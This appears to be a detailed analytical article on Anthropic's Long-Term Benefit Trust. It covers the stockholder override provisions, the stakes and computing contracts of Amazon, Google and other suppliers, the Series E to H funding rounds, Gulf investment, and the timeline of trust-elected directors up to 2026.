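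The same commenter also suggested limiting large investors by weighting each holder's votes by the square root of their shares. A holder of 10,000 shares would then have 100 votes, as many as 100 employees with one share each. Large holders could get around this rule by dividing their shares among shell companies, so the commenter proposed that shares might lose their votes when the original owner transferred them. By contrast, the certificate's group count gives employees no say.

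### What changed Stein-Perlman's view

In his notes of June 2024, Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything clearly bad in the certificate "a small positive update" and said the thresholds were the only new information of moderate importance. He considered them "pretty low" until November 2025, but could not judge them after that date without knowing who held each kind of stock.

He then tried to work out the holdings but could not complete the calculation. In a later comment, he wrote that he understood the investments better and tentatively thought the Transfer Approval Threshold was "super reasonable". Amazon's and Google's investments still confused him, and he continued to ask for the trust agreement. He had changed his mind about the size of the vote, but he still did not know whether the agreement contained an easier way to remove the trustees.

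Two legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), later described the provision as a strength. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they called it a "kill switch" and wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Jesse Fried told Gioino that trustees would probably back off if investors strongly opposed their plans, to keep their positions. Stein-Perlman had predicted the same behavior two years earlier but considered it a weakness. Fried and Stein-Perlman differ over what the trust is for. Trustees who retreat under pressure may be acceptable if the trust is meant to influence the company without driving investors away, but not if it is meant to stop a dangerous release that investors badly want.

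### Where the override was

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026, while preparing to list its shares. loops read the new version and reported on October 7 that it contained no provision allowing other stockholders to override the trust. It did contain a procedure for converting the Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but this required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock.

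Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar problem in the earlier certificate. On one reading, the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not remove the holder's powers while the stock existed. This seemed to conflict with the article that let stockholders and directors amend those powers. He said the reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood the document, and set the question aside.

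If that reading was correct, stockholders who reached the Transfer Approval Threshold would still have needed the trust's consent to change it through the certificate, so the vote would have been an additional safeguard for the trust. The failsafe that Anthropic and its lawyers had described would then have to be in the trust agreement. loops reached this conclusion about the 2026 certificate. The lawyers had written that all the documents used "a single, harmonized set of processes", so the agreement may well have contained the same percentages. Fried and Reiter's account of the kill switch is consistent with this, as it does not require the power to be in the certificate.

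An override in the trust agreement could also be easier to use. Suppose stockholders amended the agreement to let themselves appoint the trustees. The certificate would not change, and the Class T stock would still carry the right to elect most of the board. But the new trustees would hold that stock and could use it to replace the trust's directors. If the agreement did not separately require the board's approval, the 75% board vote in the certificate would not prevent this.

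The certificate also refers to a private contract, the Voting Agreement, which defines who counts as a founder. The group count depends on that definition. If it included only founders who still worked at the company, for example, one founder's departure could change the count. According to loops, the certificate implies that the trust is a party to this contract, which might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, though loops had no evidence that it did.

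### The end of the secrecy

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic was already meeting potential investors in its public offering but still had not disclosed the trust's governing terms, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. Four days later the company filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement among them.

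The agreement became public more than three years after Anthropic created the trust. Anthropic had not met earlier requests for the agreement, and disclosed it when the company wanted to sell shares to the public. The S-1 also set out new control rights for the listed company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these rights let the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

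Publication in 2026 alone does not show what the trustees' position was in earlier years. The trust did not have to make public filings, so the trustees and stockholders could have amended the agreement privately before then. The certificates also do not show how the votes were divided among founders, employees and investors at each stage, so outsiders cannot tell from them how close any coalition came to having the votes it needed.

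There is no public record of stockholders using the supermajority provision or trying to organize a vote under it. In June 2026, Fried described the arrangement to Gioino as untested. Anthropic has changed some of the trust's terms, such as by increasing its seats from three of five to four of seven, but there is no public sign that it did so against the trustees' wishes. A private warning from investors or founders would be much harder to detect, because outsiders couldn't tell trustees who gave in to one from trustees who agreed with the company.

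## 2023 to 2026: Amazon, Google and other suppliers invest

By the end of June 2026, Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion for stock and convertible notes, and Anthropic had agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing. Google and Microsoft also own part of Anthropic and rent it computing power to train and run Claude, while Nvidia makes some of the chips. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, so they cannot help elect directors or vote with other stockholders to change the trust. But Anthropic depends on its suppliers every day, and Google can hold back some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

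### Google

The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had bought its first stake in Anthropic, roughly 10%, for about $300 million. In October 2023, Google promised up to $2 billion more and paid $500 million of it immediately, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google promised another $40 billion in April 2026. ChatAI's *Google to Back Anthropic With $40 Billion in Capital and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) put Google's total backing at about $43 billion including that promise, which implies about $3 billion before then.

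Court documents, the best evidence of Google's rights in those years, showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and that its contract capped its stake at 15%, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). The New York Times, which obtained such documents in March 2025, reported that Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

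In April 2026, Google promised to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* relayed that Google would also supply five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years.

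By October, the S-1 listed only $20 billion of further financing from Google. The other $10 billion probably went into the Series H round in May. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) notes that the round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. Amazon's remaining commitment fell by $5 billion over the same period, which leaves $10 billion for Google. If Google did invest that amount in the round, it has paid about $23 billion in all.

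*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the remaining $20 billion. Anthropic may request it until December 2030 if it meets conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies and targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part of the money that depends on revenue. The amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic had drawn none of the money by June 30, 2026.

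### Amazon

Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023. It paid $1.25 billion first and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. In November 2024 it promised another $4 billion, which it paid in three installments, the last in late 2025. In its quarterly report for January to March 2026, Amazon (2026) confirmed that it had invested a total of $8.0 billion, all in convertible notes. These notes were loans that both sides expected to become stock.

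Some of the notes converted into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025, and more followed in early 2026. Zinner explained that the other $6.2 billion did not convert because that would have taken Amazon above a 12% limit on its ownership. Those notes pay no interest. When they fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

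In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock and promised up to $20 billion more. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) called the price more favorable than other recent investors had obtained. Amazon paid at a $350 billion valuation when other investors were offering more than $800 billion. At the higher valuation, its $5 billion of stock would have been worth over $11 billion. Google paid the same price but had signed its agreement in March, closer to the February round that set the price.

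None of the $20 billion was available at the start. In its filing, Amazon tied the money to its delivery of computing capacity to Anthropic, though press reports described the conditions as commercial milestones. The arrangement resembles supplier credit, because Anthropic can draw more of Amazon's money as Amazon delivers more capacity, which Anthropic must pay for.

Amazon could also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. It appears to have invested the full $5 billion in May, since Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) puts its second-quarter purchases at $10 billion, and the S-1 lists only $15 billion as remaining. Amazon has no board seat.

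### Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom

On November 18, 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, in a joint announcement. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Anthropic counted part of the two investments in its Series G round of February 2026.

The amount each company has paid is harder to establish. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with its partners' filings. Microsoft did not name Anthropic in any of its 2026 filings, and Nvidia had last named it in a quarterly report of November 2025.

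Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, finances Anthropic without giving it cash. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent, according to Rijo. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes at the end of September 2026, which suggests that Anthropic had not yet issued any to Broadcom.

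| Company | Paid by mid-2026 | Promised but not yet paid | What it holds | Limit on its stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion | up to $15 billion | non-voting preferred stock and convertible notes | 12% |
| Google | probably about $23 billion | up to $20 billion | non-voting preferred stock | 14.99% |
| Microsoft | not disclosed | up to $5 billion, less what it has paid | stock | none disclosed |
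| Nvidia | not disclosed | up to $10 billion, less what it has paid | stock | none disclosed |

### Large stakes without votes

Like FTX, a supplier with non-voting stock cannot vote those shares in board elections. If a supplier owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and those 20 carry no votes, a majority is 41 of the other 80 shares, instead of 51 of all 100.

Amazon's notes carry no votes either, but they rise in value with Anthropic's shares. INDmoney added the June 2026 values of Amazon's preferred stock and notes and divided the sum by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to estimate an economic stake of 19.7%. It warned that this figure reflected exposure, not votes or a count of shares.

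Investors' influence over the trust was therefore far out of proportion to the amounts they invested. Series A investors, who put in $124 million, could block one of the two ways stockholders could change the trust. Amazon invested about 145 times as much, but its investment did not count towards either.

Amazon and Google can each waive the limit on their own ownership, so these limits may protect the trust less than they seem to. Any extra shares would still carry no votes while Amazon or Google held them. But if either company sold those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, Anthropic, as a listed company, would generally convert them into voting stock.

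US disclosure rules define a company's principal stockholders and related parties largely by their voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that because these investors hold no votes, Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the sections of the prospectus meant to show such ties. The terms appear elsewhere in the filing, but Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out Google's revenue targets, Amazon's capacity milestones and several conversion prices.

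### Why a higher valuation produced losses

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion. Its operating loss was only $567 million. Most of the remaining loss came from the rising value of its convertible notes, as Nolan explained in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

For example, a company borrows $10 and agrees that the lender may exchange the note for ten shares, then worth $1 each. The share price rises to $7, so the note is now worth $70, the value of the ten shares. If the company records its notes at their current value, its debt has grown from $10 to $70 and it must report a loss of $60, though it has paid nothing. If the lender converts, the debt disappears and the lender owns ten shares.

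Anthropic's convertible notes have a face value of $6.2 billion, and the company valued them at $130.5 billion on September 30, 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, that was about $70.91 for each share the notes could convert into. That implies roughly 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon lent about $3.37 per share. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic charged $94.3 billion against its earnings for the increase in the notes' value.

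Mowshowitz dismissed the loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year as an effect of the stock's rise. He considered the notes already converted for practical purposes, and pointed out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over those six months. He is right that the loss is no sign of financial trouble, but it does reflect a real cost to the other stockholders. If Amazon converts, it will receive shares for a small fraction of their current price, and everyone else will own a smaller part of the company.

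Amazon's accounts show the other side of the transaction:

| Date | Preferred stock | Notes | Total value | Amazon had paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $14.8 billion | $45.8 billion | $60.6 billion | $8 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $74.2 billion | $8 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion | $190.4 billion | $18 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $92.5 billion | $146.2 billion | $238.7 billion | $18 billion |

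When a new funding round reveals a higher price, Amazon raises the value of its Anthropic preferred stock and counts the increase as profit. It doesn't count increases in the value of its Anthropic notes as profit until the notes convert. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion on the preferred stock and another $4.5 billion on notes that had converted. After the Series H round, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, most of it from Anthropic.

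Anthropic raised no new round in the third quarter, so Amazon adjusted the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by only $39 million. The notes it held gained about $48 billion, but Amazon recorded that gain outside profit. Amazon (2026) attributed a small fall in net income mainly to not repeating the $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic that it had reported a year earlier. Amazon therefore had no profit to match Anthropic's large loss that quarter.

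The two companies also value the notes differently, with Amazon's figure $15.7 billion higher than Anthropic's on September 30. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference, partly because a borrower's figure reflects its own creditworthiness, but found no explanation for one so large. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reports gains, which it attributes largely to "a private company" it does not name.

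### The competition inquiries

Competition authorities asked whether these investments amounted to a partial takeover. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy and the businesses meet a size test.

The authority closed its inquiry into Amazon in September 2024 because the deal failed the size test. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant UK market. The authority therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained such influence.

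Only the Google decision is evidence about control, and it came before most of the investment. At that point, Google had invested less than a seventh of what it has probably paid since, and it had not signed the March 2026 computing contract. Anthropic has also grown so much that it might now be large enough for a similar deal with Amazon to be reviewed.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could raise developers' costs of changing suppliers and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.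 They did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law. The public report often described the terms in general language, so it is hard to tell which rights applied to Anthropic.

Google's stake also came up in the US government's case over its search monopoly. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies. The department dropped that request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments.

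### Influence through contracts

Anthropic's computing contracts are now far larger than the investments that accompanied them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments from the amended S-1 of November 2. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, though it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

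Anthropic depends on its suppliers more than they depend on it. It spent about 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, Anthropic's average annual minimum payments equal about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Replacing a supplier would also take time. Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in April 2026, and software that runs well on one company's chips often needs reworking for another's.

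A supplier could use this position without casting a vote, by delivering late, favoring its own AI projects when capacity is short, or demanding better terms for the next contract. Google competes directly with Anthropic through its Gemini models, and Amazon has invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to invest another $35 billion if certain conditions are met. The low price at which Amazon bought Anthropic stock in April 2026 may reflect this bargaining power, although Anthropic also received a very large supply of chips in the same deal.

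Several things weaken this power. Anthropic buys from all three cloud companies, which compete for its business. A supplier that harmed Anthropic would damage its own investment, and Amazon's holding is worth more than twice the minimum it will collect under its contract. Most importantly, a supplier that wanted to stop Anthropic from delaying a product could threaten the company, but it could not replace the directors who decided on the delay.

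A supplier can also have leverage without owning stock. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which develops the rival Grok models. Zinner reported that the payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, more than the average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. After initial periods that end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This gives SpaceXAI more immediate leverage than the disclosed terms of Amazon's or Google's shares give them.

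The contracts also put pressure on the board even when no supplier is trying to influence it. If directors elected by the trust withheld a profitable model for a year because they doubted its safety, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments, and Google could defer part of its $20 billion if Anthropic's revenue fell below the secret targets. The directors could still withhold the model, but doing so would cost Anthropic far more than before it signed the contracts.

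For now, Anthropic could bear much of that cost. On September 30, 2026, it had $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It also had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Google's $20 billion would add less than 14% to that total, so the threat of losing it is weak while Anthropic can raise money elsewhere.

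## 2024 to May 2026: financial investors and the largest rounds

Amazon, Google and the other suppliers both own part of Anthropic and sell to it, so they can earn money from it even if its shares do poorly. Funds that invest other people's money can profit only from the shares, so their decisions are a better test of what investors will pay for a company whose board they do not choose.

Anthropic sold $111.5 billion of stock in four rounds between March 2025 and May 2026, much of it to financial investors. In November 2024, before the first of these rounds, the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

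### The rounds

There is less public information about the Series D, in early 2024, than about later rounds. Press reports at the time described a $750 million investment led by Menlo Ventures at a valuation of about $18 billion. Soon afterwards, FTX's estate began selling its Anthropic shares at a price that implied a similar valuation of roughly $17 billion.

Anthropic announced each of the later rounds itself and usually reported its "run-rate revenue", which projects recent revenue over a full year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned far less than that over the past twelve months. The Series E announcement contains no revenue figure, so the one in the table is the figure for the start of 2025 from the Series F announcement (Anthropic, 2025).

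| Round | Announced | Amount | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Lead investors | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 3, 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | Lightspeed Venture Partners | about $1 billion (start of 2025) |
| Series F | September 2, 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads | over $5 billion (August 2025) |
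| Series G | February 12, 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | GIC and Coatue | $14 billion |
| Series H | May 28, 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | over $47 billion |

The amount raised grew almost nineteenfold from the Series E to the Series H, but Anthropic sold about the same share of the company in each round. Leaving aside stock issued for other reasons, buyers in the four rounds would together have held about a quarter of the company after the Series H, and someone who owned 10% before the Series E and bought nothing more would have held about 7.5%.

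Some of the $111.5 billion overlaps with the suppliers' investments. The Series H included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Anthropic (2026). Adding the whole $65 billion round to those companies' earlier commitments would therefore count $15 billion twice. The other $50 billion came from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as well as from financial investors. The Series G also overlaps with Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments, but Anthropic (2026) did not say by how much.

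### Who bought the shares

The investors became larger and more conventional as the rounds grew. Venture capital firms such as Lightspeed and Menlo were prominent in the Series E, although Fidelity, which manages mutual funds, also took part. The later rounds added more managers of mutual funds and pension money, including T. Rowe Price and Capital Group. They also added the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the investment arms of large banks, and GIC and Temasek, which invest for the government of Singapore. The Series G announcement names 37 investors besides Microsoft and Nvidia.

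Few of these investors could have expected their own board seat. Lightspeed put $1 billion into the Series E, according to VentureBeat, for about 1.6% of the company. A firm that leads a start-up's early round often buys ten times that percentage and asks for a board seat in return. Mutual funds seldom want a seat, since their managers hold hundreds of stocks and plan to sell on the public market if a company disappoints them.

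Lightspeed, Fidelity, D1 Capital Partners, General Catalyst and Jane Street appear in all four announcements. They bought again after holding shares under the trust for a year or more, so they evidently found it tolerable. But the trust had not visibly harmed them in that time, and their first purchases had risen many times in value. None of the four announcements mentions the trust.

### One director for all the preferred investors

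The holders of voting preferred stock together elect one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led the Series C. In 2024 the certificate called the stockholders who filled this seat the "Electing Preferred Holders", and Stein-Perlman wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that he did not know who they were.

Anthropic has not said which of the later investors received voting rights. In the S-1, it describes the holders of its new non-voting Class N stock as primarily "strategic business partners", which suggests that most of the financial investors held voting shares by the time of the listing, and probably before it. If so, they could help elect Razavi or a successor. They also belonged to the group of preferred stockholders whose approval could help to change the trust.

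These investors paid about 250 times as much as the Series C had raised but gained no second board seat. By October 2026, their director had gone from one vote in five to one in seven, because the trust and the common stockholders had each gained a seat, as the list of directors by loops shows. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) notes that the trust had held its fourth seat since February, the month of the $30 billion Series G.

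Razavi also lost a special power over some board decisions. Earlier versions of the certificate allowed an investors' rights agreement, then private, to list matters that needed more than an ordinary board vote. Those matters required approval from either the investors' director or at least 61% of the serving directors.

The 61% threshold required four votes on a board of five, because three directors make up only 60%. If Razavi objected to something on the list, it could go ahead only if all four other directors supported it. Even with three directors in office, the trust would have needed the vote of either Razavi or the director elected by common stockholders to approve such a matter. On a full board of seven, the same rule would have required five votes, one more than the trust's four.

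This was weaker than the vetoes that venture investors usually negotiate, because a united board could override it, but it gave the preferred stockholders some protection against a board on which the trust held a bare majority. loops found that the provision was no longer in the certificate by October 2026, but thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers. Rijo reported that Anthropic made that agreement public later that month by filing it with the S-1.

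The certificate itself still gave the investors' director one approval right. The board can issue authorized stock by a simple majority, but if the investors' director has not approved certain issues, such as a new stock option plan for employees, anti-dilution provisions take effect. These provisions compensate earlier investors when a company issues new stock at a lower price than they paid. In the strictest version, an investor who paid $10 for a preferred share that converts into one common share may convert it into two if the company later issues stock at $5. Most companies use a milder formula. Razavi could not have used this right to stop an option plan, but by withholding approval she could have further reduced the founders' and employees' percentage of the company.

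Razavi's ordinary vote may have mattered more than any of this. With one of the trust's four seats vacant, six directors were serving in October 2026: three elected by the trust, the chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Razavi. The certificate gives the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. The two founders could therefore defeat the trust's three directors if Razavi sided with them, but would lose by four votes to two if she sided with the trust's directors.

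The listing ended the separate seat. Holders of voting stock now elect three directors in a general vote. A single share belonging to the founders carries a majority of that vote, so investors cannot elect a director the founders oppose.

### What protected investors besides votes

These buyers may have found the trust easier to accept because they were getting preferred stock. The certificate gives that stock liquidation preferences, the right to be repaid first. If Anthropic's preferences had the standard form, they would have protected the Series H investors well against a fall in the company's value.

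Suppose directors elected by the trust had withheld a model, revenue had collapsed, and another company had then bought Anthropic for $400 billion. The Series H investors' 6.7% would have been worth about $27 billion as common stock, so they would have used their preference instead and recovered their full $65 billion. Founders, employees and those early investors who did better by converting to common stock would have shared the rest.

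This protection applies when a company is sold or closes. It does not help an investor who wants to sell shares in a weak market, and it normally ends at a public offering. The Series H investors had it for less than six months. During that time, though, if a decision by the trust's directors had halved Anthropic's value, these investors would not necessarily have lost half their money.

### Money from the Gulf

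In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. His main reason was the amount of money available in the Middle East, which he estimated at $100 billion or more. He thought Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the forefront of AI without access to that money.

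Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich authoritarian rulers. He called this a real drawback, but thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, because he had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and he opposed building the largest AI data centers in the Gulf, where he thought governments might seize or exploit them. He answered that owning shares was different from controlling the technology, and that Anthropic would accept a purely financial investment that gave the investor no such control.

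A further objection is that a company hoping for an investor's money in its next round may become reluctant to refuse that investor's other requests. Amodei acknowledged this problem, which is harder to address by limiting shareholders' rights. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions and to hold firm if the investors asked for any.

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, was among the significant investors in the Series F, which closed about six weeks later, and invested again in the Series G. MGX co-led the Series G and also took part in the Series H. The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* describes MGX as a technology investment fund based in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic did not disclose how much either fund invested.

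Another Gulf investor, an Abu Dhabi company, had already bought $500 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. That money went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, while the new investments went to Anthropic and could create an expectation of further investment.

The trust does little to address this kind of influence. Its trustees have no shares to protect, but the directors they elect must still consider how the company will pay for its computers. The trust's right to advance notice of large share transfers does not help, because a fund buying part of a 7% or 8% stake would get far less than half the voting power. Having many willing investors protected Anthropic better. With 37 named in the Series G, it could probably have replaced any one fund's contribution, at least while demand for its shares stayed so high.

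### Money raised, money held and money promised

By its October 2026 S-1, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. The four rounds from Series E to Series H account for $111.5 billion of that. Most of the rest came from the suppliers.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic "has spent very little money". The $10 billion difference between the two figures is roughly how much more Anthropic had spent than it received from customers. Its total spending was much larger, but revenue covered most of it. Anthropic had kept most of the money from the recent rounds in reserve.

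Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than that reserve. Mowshowitz put the computing commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended filing a week later, on November 2, put them at $895.4 billion. That is more than six times all the capital Anthropic had raised, and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

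Most of this money is not due soon. The $131 billion would cover the roughly $70 billion due in the twelve months after September 30 almost twice over, even if customers paid nothing. According to Zinner, the public offering and the private sale alongside it then added about $117 billion after fees, although Google and the chip designer AMD had already committed $12.5 billion of this.

The size of Anthropic's cash reserve affects how much influence investors have. Investors who do not choose the board can still refuse to buy the next issue of shares, and this threat is strongest when a company is about to run out of cash. Anthropic raised money long before it needed it, so its directors could disappoint investors for a year or two without needing more money from them. Over a longer period, however, Anthropic's commitments mean that it will have to raise more money or renegotiate its contracts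 unless revenue keeps growing quickly. Investors could then ask for a change in the trust as a condition of investing.

### What the valuations can show

Investors paid increasingly high prices for Anthropic after the trust gained its majority rights, so the trust did not prevent the company from raising money. But the prices don't show whether investors would have paid more if they had not given up control of the board.

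The valuation in a funding round already includes any discount investors apply because of the trust, so it doesn't show how large that discount is. A valuation of $965 billion is equally consistent with no discount and with a 10% discount on a company that investors would value at $1.07 trillion without the trust. Measuring the discount would require seeing what investors would bid for an identical Anthropic without a trust.

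Anthropic could also have afforded a discount of that size. The Series H valued the company at $900 billion before the new money. If investors would have valued it at $1 trillion without the trust, the existing owners would have given up 6.1% of the company to raise $65 billion, instead of 6.7%. The difference was worth about $6 billion, but nobody would have noticed it at the time. Anthropic's pre-money valuation had risen from $380 billion to $900 billion in the previous 15 weeks. At that rate, two weeks of growth would have made up for the discount.

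Revenue growth explains Anthropic's rising valuation at least as well as any investor confidence in the trust does. Between the Series E and the Series H, the valuation rose about sixteenfold while run-rate revenue rose about 47-fold, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from roughly 60 to about 20. Investors pay a high multiple of revenue for a small company because they expect it to grow, and the multiple usually shrinks as it does, so the fall does not show a growing discount for the trust.

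Comparing Anthropic's valuations before and after November 2024, when the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, is little help in judging whether investors paid less because of the trust's power. The valuation rose from about $18 billion in early 2024 to $61.5 billion in March 2025. But Anthropic had announced in 2023 that the trust would eventually elect a majority. Investors in early 2024 could already have deducted for this, which would have left little to deduct in November.

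Comparisons with other companies are a poor way to judge how Anthropic would have done without a trust. OpenAI, its closest rival, has different products, revenue and costs. Its investors do not choose most of the directors either, because a non-profit foundation appoints the board of its business.

The buyers were the investors most willing to accept the terms. A fund that refuses to own a company with a self-appointing group of trustees does not appear in the announcements, and its absence lowers the price only if too few others take its place. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) described investors as still investing billions in AI despite worries about runaway spending and shaky markets. With so many buyers, the company can largely set the terms, which would explain why investors' share of the board shrank while they paid more.

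The trust could even have raised Anthropic's value. Anthropic credited its growth partly to its focus on safety, and a trust that made this focus more credible might have helped it attract customers and researchers. The prices are consistent with such a premium too, though a very large discount seems unlikely. If the trust had halved Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, investors would have valued the same company without it at over $1.9 trillion, about 41 times its run-rate revenue.

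Slower growth would be a harder test, because investors would have less reason to overlook terms they disliked. Growth did slow in the third quarter of 2026, to about 45% over three months by Mowshowitz's estimate. In November, Anthropic still priced its public offering above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a slightly higher multiple than Series H investors had paid on run-rate revenue, and the new stockholders had no liquidation preference. The founders had also gained a majority of the general vote by then, so the price reflects investors' views of the founders' control as well as the trust's.

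## 2023 to 2026: how the trust filled its board seats

From November 2024, investors in the large rounds bought shares in a company whose trust had the right to elect most of the directors. Directors elected by the trust did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, 17 months after the trust gained that right, and they lost the majority 38 days later when one of them resigned.

### Four directors in two years

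In May 2024, several months later than planned, the trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data-software company Confluent. Another director, Luke Muehlhauser, left at about the same time. By November, the trust had gained the right to fill two more seats, but it elected nobody else until May 2025.

Until then the board had only four directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investors' director Yasmin Razavi, and Kreps. If the 75% rule for changing the trust's stock counted only serving directors, the other three could have met it without Kreps because the trust had left seats empty. There is no sign that they tried to do so.

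On May 28, 2025, Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chairman of Netflix, took the fifth board seat. TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors* quoted the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praising Hastings's leadership experience and philanthropy. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and an official in the first Trump administration, joined on February 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on April 14, bringing the board to seven. Anthropic announced that his arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority.

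| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Trust-elected directors serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | Planned first election | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 28, 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 13, 2026 | Liddell joins | 4 of 7 | 3 |
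| April 14, 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Anthropic had publicly promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board by 2027, and it met that promise about a year early. The company's fundraising had triggered a faster schedule in its certificate, and the trust was late only by that schedule.

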